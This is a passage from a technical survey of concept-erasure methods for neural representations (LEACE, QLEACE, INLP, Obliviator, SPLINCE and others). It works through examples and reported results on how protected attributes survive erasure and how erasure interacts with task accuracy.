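Across a layer of such units, linear erasure removes the z terms and leaves the tz terms. If t is equally often positive and negative, tz averages zero for both values of z, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. A later layer that also receives t can recover the concept, because t · tz = z. The tz terms exist even in an untrained network. Refitting removes the linear signal, which would be easier to use. Training then strengthens the tz terms and teaches the next block to use them.

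The dividing line between the two outcomes can vary between experiments. The table shows only one run per setting. In a second version of the experiment, with five runs and slightly different data, refitting every 20 steps led first to linear rebuilding and then, after several hundred steps, to the product code.

When Fel and colleagues removed the block after the projection, leaving a linear classifier, the network could not use the product. Its accuracy fell to chance because each refit deleted more of the task features. Erasing just before a linear final layer therefore prevents the network from using the product, but frequent refitting there can destroy the classifier's accuracy.

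The pretrained image model, DINOv2, gave a similar result. With LEACE at the ninth block and the whole network training, a new linear probe for the background had an area under the ROC curve of 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two blocks later, linear probes could detect the background again. With LEACE at the last layer, even a new nonlinear probe did poorly, so the concept does not always survive in nonlinear form.

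### LEACE inside a privacy system

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, refitted LEACE during training to hide a private attribute from the recipient of a transmission. A sender encodes an image or a sound into 128 numbers and transmits them over a noisy channel. The recipient should be able to predict the task label from them, but not the private attribute. They argue that a frozen projection removes only the directions that revealed the concept when the projection was fitted, and an encoder that keeps training can encode the concept in others.

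They fit a separate LEACE map for each task label, because erasing only the overall difference leaves conditional leakage. In He and colleagues' tests, the area under the ROC curve for the concept among examples with the same label was 0.771 after ordinary LEACE in one setting and 0.860 to 0.900 in another. Training runs as follows:

1. For 18 epochs, the encoder and classifier learn only the task.
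2. For six epochs, the encoder stays fixed while two attackers learn to predict the concept.
3. For 28 epochs, everything trains together, and every fifth epoch the maps are refitted to recent representations.

At deployment the true label is unknown, so the classifier makes a first prediction, uses it to choose a map, and predicts again from the erased vector. The system also includes an adversary with gradient reversal, as well as a bottleneck that penalizes how much information the vector carries.

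The tasks were to recognise smiling in CelebA (the concept was gender), gender in FairFace (race, in seven groups) and spoken keywords (speakers, in ten groups). Each cell below gives task accuracy, then a nonlinear attacker's accuracy. The label-only floor is the accuracy of the best attacker that knows only the task label.

| Dataset | Label-only floor | No protection | Gradient reversal | LEACE refitted in training |
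|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 58.0% | 85.1%, 56.9% | 84.0%, 70.6% | 86.2%, 54.8% |
| FairFace | 18.9% | 74.3%, 17.2% | 74.2%, 18.0% | 75.5%, 16.2% |
| Speech | 12.7% | 93.2%, 10.8% | 92.9%, 10.5% | 92.5%, 10.9% |

The gain is small. On CelebA, the attacker did 2.1 points worse than it did against the unprotected network, where it was already below the floor. The 15.8-point advantage over gradient reversal is mostly due to gradient reversal performing badly, since it leaked far more than the unprotected network.

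Even the 2.1 points are doubtful, because stronger attackers were possible. The main attacker, which saw the full vector, identified gender 54.8% of the time. A second attacker that saw only the classifier's predictions reached 57.4%, and anyone with the full vector could compute those predictions and do as well. A deeper attacker, trained afterwards, reached 57.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. In the method's favour, another attacker with ten times the training scored 53.5% against the protected network and 57.2% against the unprotected one, over three runs.

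It is also unclear whether LEACE caused the gain. When Eid and colleagues switched off all the privacy terms, the attacker's accuracy on CelebA was 55.3%, the same as with the full system, and task accuracy was slightly higher. Linear probes, which LEACE is supposed to stop, did slightly better with LEACE (52.6% and 54.1% in two versions) than without it (51.9% and 52.2%). The bottleneck was present in all of these versions and is the more likely cause.

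Refitting during training differed most from post-hoc LEACE, which is fitted once to a finished encoder. Task accuracy on CelebA was 86.3% with refitting and 60.7% with post-hoc LEACE; on FairFace it was 75.6% and 52.7%. Post-hoc LEACE hid gender slightly better from a linear probe, which scored 50.2%, compared with 53.8% with refitting.

A loss of 25 points is surprising, since LEACE caused a loss of about two points on the biographies. The paper does not report retraining the classifier on the erased vectors, so the comparison may mainly show that a classifier needs to adapt to erasure. The comparison also does not test the argument against a frozen projection, because the encoder in the post-hoc version had stopped training. Fel and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for that argument.

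The ten speaker groups in the first speech experiment were arbitrary and had nothing to do with sound, so Eid and colleagues ran a second one with speakers grouped by the acoustics of their voices. The attacker then scored 22.6% with refitted LEACE, 23.3% with no protection and 28.3% with gradient reversal. The difference between refitted LEACE and no protection was not statistically significant, and refitted LEACE lowered task accuracy by 1.8 points.

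The lack of a guarantee on new data also matters in practice. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) reports substantial leakage on new data after LEACE in a speech-processing network.

### Erasing more than the averages

If a concept can survive in products of features, one could try to erase it there too. A quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of entries, learns nothing about a concept if all the concept's groups have the same average and covariance matrix. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives QLEACE, which makes both equal across groups with the smallest possible edit.

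They applied it to training images rather than to hidden representations, and the concept they erased was the class that the network had to learn. The experiment therefore tests how well networks learn from what an eraser leaves behind. For a single pixel, QLEACE maps a value x from class i to

m̄ + (s̄ / sᵢ)(x − mᵢ),

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the class's mean and standard deviation, and m̄ and s̄ are their averages over the classes.

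Quirke and Belrose trained several kinds of network on small photographs and house numbers. They measured learning difficulty by the area under the curve of validation loss against the number of training images, so a higher value means slower learning. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after standardising each pixel. MLPs are plain layered networks, LeNet is an early convolutional network, ConvNeXt is a modern one, and Swin is a vision transformer.

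| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

LEACE slowed learning in every architecture, although the difference for ConvNeXt in this table is within the variation between runs. Widening the networks did not remove the effect. All the networks still learned, so removing linear class information from the input makes a class harder to learn but not impossible.

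QLEACE slowed the simpler networks even more, but it sometimes backfired with ConvNeXt and Swin. These networks learned very slowly for about 16 epochs, then their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on the original images. The same happened in MLPs with two or three layers on another dataset, CIFARNet.

Quirke and Belrose attribute this to traces left by the eraser, which transforms each class differently. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and two classes both have a mean of 0.5 but have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. QLEACE stretches the first class by a factor of 2 and shrinks the second by a third, so both have a standard deviation of 0.2. The possible values then run from −0.5 to 1.5 in the first class and from 0.17 to 0.83 in the second. A pixel at 0.95 can only belong to the first class, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn this.

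Eid and colleagues also use a different map for each group, but their groups are task labels, so the choice of map can add information about the task label but not directly about the concept. QLEACE would need the concept label for every example, including at deployment, and could add information about the concept to the representation.

Quirke and Belrose tried two methods to avoid the problem. The first deletes the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most, using the same map for every image. It cannot add class information, but in most of their tests networks learned more easily from the resulting images than from images edited with LEACE alone, perhaps because the map worked like data augmentation. The second adjusts the images directly by gradient descent until the classes' averages and covariances nearly match. It slowed learning in every architecture they tested without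 backfiring, but it doesn't produce a map that can be applied to new examples, so it cannot serve as a layer inside a network.

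## What an attacker can still recover after removal

After linear erasure, an attacker can often still recover the concept easily with a nonlinear probe. In a 2026 test of LEACE on photographs of faces, linear probes did little better than chance on new images, but small neural networks still recovered most of the attributes. Since 2022, researchers have built erasers that aim to stop nonlinear attackers too. The best of these reduce an attacker's accuracy to within a few percentage points of chance, though statistical tests can still detect the concept.

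### A concept stored as distance

Suppose h has two entries. When z = 0, h is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), all at distance 1 from the origin. When z = 1, h is equally likely to be (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, −2), all at distance 2. Both groups average (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing.

A linear score cannot even rank the groups, because whenever a z = 1 point scores higher than a z = 0 point, the points opposite them across the origin have the reverse order. But |h₁| + |h₂| is 1 whenever z = 0 and 2 whenever z = 1. A network with four ReLU units can recover z perfectly by computing this sum, since |h₁| = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(−h₁) and likewise for h₂.

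### How an audit can mislead

An audit needs a new probe because, as Elazar and Goldberg found, new attackers can recover the concept even when the adversary used in training does no better than chance. It also needs new data because the guarantee in *LEACE* covers only the examples used to fit the erasure map.

He et al. measured how much these choices matter. They applied LEACE to the vectors that four image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) produce for CelebA faces, and tested 85 combinations of a task and an attribute to hide. In each round they fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that an attacker scores a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

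| Attacker after LEACE | AUROC, range over the four encoders |
|---|---|
| Linear, trained and tested on the eraser's data | 0.5 |
| Linear, trained and tested on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network, trained and tested on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

LEACE guarantees the 0.5. The small linear leakage on new people is about what estimation error would produce. He and colleagues give a rough upper estimate for a linear attacker that exploits only this error:

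Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of fitting examples and p is the share of them with the attribute. Here d is 768 and n is about 93,000, so the estimate is 0.55 for an attribute that half the faces have and 0.62 for one that 5% have. More fitting data would therefore reduce the linear leakage, but it would not stop the neural network, which reads information that LEACE does not target. The network had two hidden layers and almost no tuning, so a more determined attacker might do better still.

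How much an attacker can recover depends on the probe's training data as well as the test data. The best linear probe trained on the eraser's own data gives the same output for every input, so it scores at chance on any test set. A probe trained on a separate sample from the same population can find the small difference left after erasure. In practice, researchers have found that linear classifiers trained on the removal data scored at random, while those trained on separate data did better.

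The right baseline is not always chance, since the task label may itself reveal the concept. For binary labels, an attacker who knows only y can reach an AUROC of

½ + ½ |P(y=1 | z=1) − P(y=1 | z=0)|.

He and colleagues also tested hospital X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone scores 0.886. After LEACE, the attacker scored 0.804, which is below this label-only baseline. A score above the baseline would prove that the vectors leak something beyond the diagnosis, but a lower score doesn't rule out a leak, because an attacker could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

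### Linear erasure with more features

A linear eraser could remove a nonlinear concept if it had the right features. In the example above, adding h₁² and h₂² to the representation would make the concept linear. A kernel gives indirect access to such features. It is a function κ(a, b) that equals the inner product of the features of a and b, even when there are too many features to list.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) rewrote the R-LACE game so that it needs only these inner products. They then trained a network to turn each original vector into one whose features match the projected features.

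On GloVe word vectors, attackers using the same kernel and settings as the erasure predicted gender with 49% to 75% accuracy, depending on the kernel, compared with over 99% before erasure. But changing the settings defeated the protection. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial attacker averaged 59% accuracy with the same settings and 98% with different ones. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the erasure used, and erasing with a combination of kernels gave no better protection.

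A common test of bias would not have detected this. It compares men's and women's names by how much closer they are to words for scientific fields than to words for artistic ones. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why the protection fails to transfer. The projection stops attackers that are linear in one kernel's features, but nonlinear patterns can remain among those features, just as they can among the entries of h.

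### Moving vectors to a probe's boundary

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, used a neural network as the probe, so that nobody has to choose the features in advance. Let f(h) be the probe's score, positive for one group and negative for the other. Their method, IGBP, moves each vector towards the boundary, where f is zero:

h ← h − f(h) ∇f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖².

With a linear probe, this is the same projection as in INLP, but with a nonlinear probe, each vector moves in its own direction. The usual log loss would work badly here, because its gradient is close to zero for the examples the probe classifies most confidently, the same examples that reveal the concept most strongly.

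In the example, a probe could use f(h) = h₁² + h₂² − 2.5. One step moves the points at distance 2 from the origin to distance 1.625, and those at distance 1 to 1.75. The groups are now close together, but a new probe could still separate them, because the group that was nearer the origin is now farther away. IGBP therefore trains a new probe on the moved vectors and repeats the step.

Iskander and colleagues compared the methods on GloVe. Their nonlinear attacker was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a different kind of model from the networks that IGBP trains against.

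| Method | Gender, linear attacker | Gender, nonlinear attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelised erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

IGBP removed much more than the other methods, but 69.9% is still well above chance.

### Making the vectors independent of the concept

Linear guardedness requires z to have zero covariance with every entry of h, while full independence requires this for every function of h. Akbari and colleagues aimed for full independence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between features of h and features of z. With a suitable kernel, these features are rich enough that HSIC is zero only if h and z are independent.

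Their method, Obliviator, alternates between two steps:

1. It trains an encoder on the finished vectors to lower HSIC with z while keeping it high with the original vectors and, if available, with the task label.
2. It picks out features of the result that preserve useful information and have zero covariance with z. The next round starts from these features.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on biographies and tweets and reported the accuracy of the strongest of several nonlinear attackers. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to that of always guessing the more common group, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points higher.

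Removing gender from BERT vectors also made profession much harder to predict. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report that when Obliviator had lowered gender accuracy to about 56%, profession accuracy had fallen from about 80% to about 56% without task labels and 61% with them. Akbari and colleagues found a much smaller loss on vectors from DeepSeek, a larger language model, when they used task labels. They take this as evidence that the loss depends on how a particular model entangles gender with profession, and need not reflect an unavoidable link between the two. Task accuracy also fell further when they skewed the tweets so that race and sentiment were correlated.

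Simai and colleagues kept the HSIC penalty on z but preserved the other information in a simpler way. Their encoder turns h into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder must rebuild h from the code and z. Since the decoder receives z separately, the code can drop z without worsening the reconstruction. The method used no task labels. At the same gender accuracy of about 56%, its profession accuracy was about 74%. The comparison uses each method's best of five runs, so typical results may be worse.

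### Stronger tests of a nonlinear eraser

Simai and colleagues also attacked their codes with other kinds of probe. For tweets where the task was to predict mentions and the concept was race, a neural network recovered race with 52.9% accuracy, a kernel support vector machine with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%. Guessing gives 50.1%, so an audit using only the neural network would have found less than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbour classifier found.

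A permutation test, which requires no trained probe, checked whether the codes were independent of the race labels. It compared the HSIC between codes and labels with the values obtained after randomly shuffling the labels. The test found no significant dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it found significant dependence in 13 of 20, when chance alone would produce about one. The codes therefore still contain some information about race, though detecting it takes thousands of examples.

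An attacker who knows the eraser may also be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested this on vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with toxicity as the concept. One of the methods they compared matches the mean and covariance of toxic examples to those of harmless ones. New probes detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy after this edit and 84.9% after the researchers reversed it, close to the 86.8% for unedited vectors. The edit is an invertible map, which removes no information, so accuracy fell to 71.3% only because of the probes' limits. INLP and LEACE delete directions, so their edits can't be undone this way.

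### The most that perfect erasure can keep

In the example with two distances, h takes eight equally likely values, so it contains 3 bits of information. Once we know z, four values remain possible, which leaves 2 bits. An eraser that keeps only a point's direction from the origin removes z completely and keeps the other 2 bits.

An eraser that hides z completely can keep at most H(h | z), the information left in h once z is known. This is because learning z does not change how much information a code independent of z contains, and once z is known, a code computed from h cannot contain more information than h has left.

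Simai and colleagues proved that a code reaches the limit if it is independent of z and the decoder rebuilds h perfectly. They assume that z is independent of everything else that determines h. This holds in the example because all four directions are equally common in both groups. If most z = 1 points lay on the horizontal axis and most z = 0 points on the vertical one, the direction would reveal z, so perfect erasure would also have to remove some information about direction. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will find such a code, and the permutation test shows that theirs did not.

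*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also studies how much information can survive, and derives a function that guarantees perfect erasure. The function requires that the representation take finitely many values and that its distribution be known. That distribution may be hard to estimate from a small sample, particularly because vectors from a real encoder rarely repeat exactly.

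### What guardedness means for later predictions

How much a later classifier's predictions can reveal about a linearly guarded concept depends on the number of classes in the task.

Take a task with two classes and two groups of equal size, and suppose no linear probe predicts z with accuracy above ½ + ε. A linear classifier that accepts a share a₁ of the z = 1 group and a share a₀ of the other can itself serve as a probe, by guessing z = 1 whenever it accepts. That guess is right with probability

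½ + (a₁ − a₀)/2,

so a₁ − a₀ can be at most 2ε. Reversing the guess gives the same limit for a₀ − a₁. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove an equivalent bound, which holds however unevenly the groups are spread across the task labels.

LEACE alone does not ensure this bound, because its guarantee does not limit a linear probe's accuracy, as the earlier four-point example showed.

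The argument fails with more than two classes because choosing the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT vectors of biographies after removing gender with R-LACE. They trained a linear classifier solely to reveal gender through its choice of class. With four to eight classes, that choice revealed gender almost perfectly.

This is a worst case because the classifier did not have to predict professions. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two professions, the predictions leaked much less about gender than the predictions of two-class classifiers built to reveal gender.

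## Removal when the concept is correlated with the task

When a concept is correlated with the task label, the direction that separates the concept's groups also carries information about the task. Erasing that direction can make the classifier much less accurate and still leave the concept detectable among examples with the same label.

### A worked example

Let y and z each be +1 or −1, equally often, and let them agree in 90% of examples. The representation has one entry for each, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5:

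h = (y, z) + noise.

A classifier that predicts y from the sign of h₁ does not use z and is right 97.7% of the time. Ideally, removing z would delete h₂ and leave this classifier unchanged.

LEACE does something else. The covariance between h and z is c = (0.8, 1), and its first entry is not zero because y predicts z. LEACE therefore has to change h₁ as well, and its formula gives

r(h) = (0.79s, −0.26s), where s = h₁ − 0.8h₂.

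Both entries are multiples of s, so only s remains. This guards z, because s averages 0 for both values of z. When z = +1, y is +1 in 90% of examples, where s averages 0.2, and −1 in the other 10%, where s averages −1.8. The overall average is then 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.

The noise in s has a standard deviation of 0.64, which gives these accuracies for predicting y from the sign of h₁ before erasure and from the sign of s afterwards:

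| Examples | Share | Average size of s | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y and z agree | 90% | 0.2 | 97.7% | 62.3% |
| y and z differ | 10% | 1.8 | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| All | 100% | | 97.7% | 66.0% |

Subtracting 0.8h₂ cancels most of y where the two labels agree and nearly doubles it where they differ. This makes the most common examples, those where the labels agree, the hardest to classify. Retraining cannot help because zero is already the best threshold for s.

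Information about z also remains in s. Among examples with y = +1, s averages 0.2 when z = +1 and 1.8 when z = −1. Given two random examples with different z, an attacker who knows y can use s to tell which one has z = +1 and be right 96% of the time.

The result depends on the data used to fit LEACE. In a sample where y and z are independent, c is (0, 1), and LEACE deletes h₂. Klochkov and colleagues did something similar by taking their examples of men and women only from people with brown hair. Balancing the sample this way requires enough examples of the rare combinations of y and z.

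### Why a concept probe uses task features

In the example, the average representations of the two groups differ partly because of the task. A trained probe can have the same problem, and Kumar and colleagues' proof shows how it arises even when the task features don't improve accuracy.

Their assumptions are meant to favour the probe. The encoder is frozen, and the task and the concept have separate entries in h (a "disentangled" representation). The concept's entries alone are enough to classify every example correctly. The probe is trained with a max-margin loss, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A probe trained with log loss on such data approaches the same boundary if trained long enough.

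Suppose h consists of a task feature t and a concept feature u. The examples with z = +1 lie at (t, u) = (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 2), and those with z = −1 lie at the same points negated. A probe that uses only u classifies every example correctly, and its nearest examples, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are at distance 1 from the boundary. Both have t of the same sign as z, so giving t some positive weight moves the boundary away from them. It also moves the boundary closer to (−1, 2), but that example starts at distance 2. The probe with the widest margin is t + 2u, whose nearest examples are at distance 1.34, so maximizing the margin produces a probe that uses the task feature even though the concept feature alone is sufficient.

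INLP then projects out the direction (1, 2), which changes the first entry from t to 0.8t − 0.4u. For the example at (1, 3), the first entry changes from 1 to −0.4. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first entry was right about this example and is now wrong, because the projection mixed the concept into the task feature.

Later projections cannot undo this. Each round in which the probe finds a new direction also shortens the vectors, so enough rounds can destroy the task features completely. In the worst case, the first probe relies only on task features, so INLP's first projection deletes those features and leaves the concept untouched.

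### Why an adversary can prefer the concept

Kumar and colleagues analysed adversarial training with a linear layer that turns the frozen features into a single number, which both the classifier and the adversary receive. Suppose each example has features (t, u), the task label y is the sign of t, and the concept label z is the sign of u. The examples lie at (1, 1), (2, −1) and their mirror images. If the layer outputs t, the classifier is always right, with a margin of 1, and an adversary that uses the sign of the output is right half the time.

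If the layer instead outputs 0.99t + 0.14u, no output changes sign, so the adversary's accuracy stays at 50% and cannot be used to tell the two layers apart. But the classifier's margin grows from 1 to 1.13, so its loss is lower with the layer that uses the concept.

The combined objective also favours an encoder that uses the concept, under two further assumptions about the examples nearest the boundary: y and z agree, and the concept helps the classifier more than it helps the adversary. Training would then move away from a clean encoder even if it started with one.

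### Removal should leave a clean classifier clean

Real networks may not meet these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on three real datasets and used summed word vectors for a synthetic one.

| Dataset | Task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words, such as "nobody" |
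| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race, partly inferred from wording |
| Synthetic text | Whether a text contains a number word | Length of the text |

They built versions of each dataset in which the concept and the task label agree in different shares of the examples, from 50% upwards.

To measure how much a classifier depends on the concept, they proposed a spuriousness score,

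|1 − A / A*|,

where A is the classifier's accuracy on the examples that break the correlation, and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. If the two are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. They obtained the clean classifier by training only on examples with one value of the concept, such as sentences without negation.

Synthetic text let them check the score directly by adding or deleting padding words and measuring how much the predicted probability changed. The score's correlation with this change was 0.83 in one version of the dataset and 0.95 in another, though the reported p-values imply only six data points in each.

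The score can be low even when removal reduces accuracy on the common examples. After LEACE in the worked example, accuracy on the examples that break the correlation rises from 97.7% to 99.8%, so the score is only 0.02, but the predictions now depend heavily on z and overall accuracy is 66%. Reports of the score therefore need to include overall accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues also proposed a test for any removal method. The method should not make a classifier depend on a concept it previously ignored.

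INLP failed this test. On the synthetic text, where both labels were perfectly predictable, the frozen clean classifier eventually fell to 50% accuracy at every level of correlation, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Except when the concept and the task were uncorrelated, it also ended at chance on MultiNLI and below 60% on the tweets.

Stopping INLP before accuracy drops, as Ravfogel and colleagues had recommended, did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement on the synthetic text, accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing the length of a text changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Retraining the final layer after every round reduced this to about 10 points. Even with retraining, prolonged INLP lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on three of the datasets when agreement was above 80%.

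Adversarial training did little better. On MultiNLI it lowered the spuriousness score compared with ordinary training, but the score stayed well above zero. On the two sets of tweets it did not significantly reduce the score. On synthetic text with 10% or 30% of the labels flipped at random, the score was zero with ordinary training and above zero with adversarial training.

When Kumar and colleagues started adversarial training from a clean classifier, the classifier's score rose on both MultiNLI and the synthetic text. The synthetic result is stronger evidence that the adversary caused the rise, because the classifier stayed clean under ordinary training on the same data. On MultiNLI, further training on correlated data might have raised the score even without an adversary.

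Concept probes trained on the representations of clean classifiers had about 50% accuracy when the concept and the task were uncorrelated. Their accuracy rose with the correlation because they could predict the concept from the task features.

### Two kinds of guardedness that conflict

In the worked example, LEACE hides z across the whole population but not among examples with the same y. No method can linearly hide z in both ways if y and z are correlated and the representation keeps a linear signal about the task, as He and colleagues proved.

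The covariance between h and z has two parts:

Cov(h, z) = E[Cov(h, z | y)] + Cov(E[h | y], E[z | y]).

The first part is the average covariance between h and z among examples with the same y. The second part arises because y is related to both h and z. In the worked example, the first part is (0, 0.36) and the second is (0.8, 0.64), which sum to c = (0.8, 1). LEACE makes the sum zero, so if the second part is still nonzero afterward, the first must cancel it. In that case, z remains linearly readable among examples with the same label.

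The proof takes any linear score and supposes that its average depends only on y, which is what guardedness within each label requires. Let the average be g₁ when y = 1 and g₀ when y = 0. The score's averages in the two concept groups then differ by

[P(y=1 | z=1) − P(y=1 | z=0)] × (g₁ − g₀).

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. When y and z are correlated, the first factor is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀. The score then no longer separates the task classes on average.

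Stronger erasers face the same conflict. He and colleagues proved a similar result for representations that are fully independent of z, which is the goal of nonlinear methods such as Obliviator. If such a representation still contains information about a task correlated with z, anyone who knows y can learn something about z from it. Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for the same reason.

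When y and z are uncorrelated, both kinds of guardedness can hold at once, but one still does not imply the other. For example, if both labels are balanced, the product yz alone gives no information about z, but anyone who also knows y can recover z from yz, as in the product code that Fel and colleagues found.

### How much conditional leakage remains

To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues gave the attacker both h and y and computed its AUROC among examples with the same y. They counted the amount above 0.5 as leakage and compared it before and after LEACE. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, 91.5% to 97.3% of the leakage remained after LEACE, depending on the image encoder.

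Most of this has little to do with the correlation between concept and task. Many of the pairs were only weakly correlated, and the attackers included neural networks, which LEACE does not protect against. Results from linear attackers show the effect of the correlation more clearly. On vectors from the image encoder CLIP, a linear attacker that knew y averaged an AUROC of 0.579 after LEACE, and 0.619 on the most strongly correlated third of the pairs.

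### Erasing the concept within each label

The two kinds of guardedness cannot both hold, so He and colleagues gave up the global kind. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, computes Cov(h, z | y) for each value of y, then uses LEACE to delete both resulting directions with the smallest possible affine change.

In the worked example, both directions are (0, 1), and the result is (h₁, 0.64h₁). The task classifier keeps its 97.7% accuracy. The sign of h₁ still predicts z 88% of the time, but only because it predicts y. This is acceptable if the recipient is meant to learn y, but it would not satisfy demographic parity.

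The method requires labels for both y and z during fitting, but it then applies the same map to every example without using labels, unlike Eid and colleagues' system, which uses label-specific maps.

He and colleagues ran their main test on the 19,237 hospital X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task and a chest tube as the concept. A tube shows that the patient has been treated, and classifiers are known to use it as a shortcut for the diagnosis. The table gives AUROC on new patients.

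| What is predicted | Original vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, main attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The main attacker is either a linear model or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data. LEACE and task-conditional LEACE protected about equally well against it, but task-conditional LEACE avoided 76% of the loss that LEACE caused for the linear diagnostic classifier. The neural network diagnostic classifier lost little with either eraser, so most of the diagnostic information remained in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

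As in the worked example, LEACE reduced performance most on the combination that follows the correlation, collapsed lungs with a tube. The linear classifier's AUROC for distinguishing these from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808. With task-conditional LEACE, the two AUROCs were 0.887 and 0.854.

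This loss is partly predictable. Let Δ be P(y=1 | z=1) − P(y=1 | z=0), and let d be the distance between the average scores of the two task classes within a concept group, in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and d is the same in both groups, then global guardedness lowers the AUROC for the pairs that follow a positive correlation from Φ(d/√2) to

Φ((1 − Δ) d / √2).

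In the worked example, Δ is 0.8 and d is 3.12, so the AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.67. On CelebA, a more general version of the formula, computed from the vectors before erasure, explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this part of the loss across attribute pairs. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, but the actual loss was 0.128, because guardedness holds only approximately for new patients.

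Tubes without a collapsed lung are rare, which also limits task-conditional LEACE. It had only about 100 such images to estimate one of its two directions, which probably explains why it did slightly worse than LEACE against linear attackers. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images they released, a linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE. Estimation error alone therefore does not explain the leakage that LEACE left.

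The X-ray result concerns one pair of very strongly correlated attributes. On the most strongly correlated third of the CelebA attribute pairs, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss on pairs of images from different concept groups. It had no benefit for weakly correlated attributes, and its advantage across all 85 attribute pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

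He and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts from each vector the average difference associated with its concept group. For neural-network attackers, it increased the main measure of conditional leakage by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original vectors. In the worked example, the method subtracts 0.8z from h₁. Before the subtraction, h₁ contained no information about z beyond what y provides, but afterward it reveals z to anyone who knows y.

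### Keeping the covariance with the task

Another approach keeps global guardedness but tries to protect the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, derived the smallest linear edit that satisfies two conditions:

P Cov(h, z) = 0 and P Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y).

The first condition is the one for LEACE. The second keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. No map can meet both conditions if the concept and task covariances point in the same direction. An early version of the paper called the method SPLICE, and later papers call it SPLINCE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the size of the task covariance would be a weaker condition, since its direction could still change.

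In the worked example, SPLINCE gives (2.78s, 2.22s). Its covariance with y is (1, 0.8), the same as before erasure, whereas LEACE keeps only 5.5% of the covariance vector's squared length. But both methods leave only the information in s, so accuracy is 66% with either. SPLINCE preserves the covariance by amplifying s, which also amplifies the noise, from 0.5 to 1.78 in the first entry.

The two methods also give the same predictions in general if one refits a linear final layer without penalizing its weights. For a binary concept, LEACE, SPLINCE and mean projection all delete the same direction and differ only in where they place what remains. An invertible linear map therefore converts the output of one into the output of another, and the refitted layer can absorb this map into its weights. Holstege and colleagues proved that the predictions are then identical if the loss has a unique minimum.

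The methods can differ in two cases:

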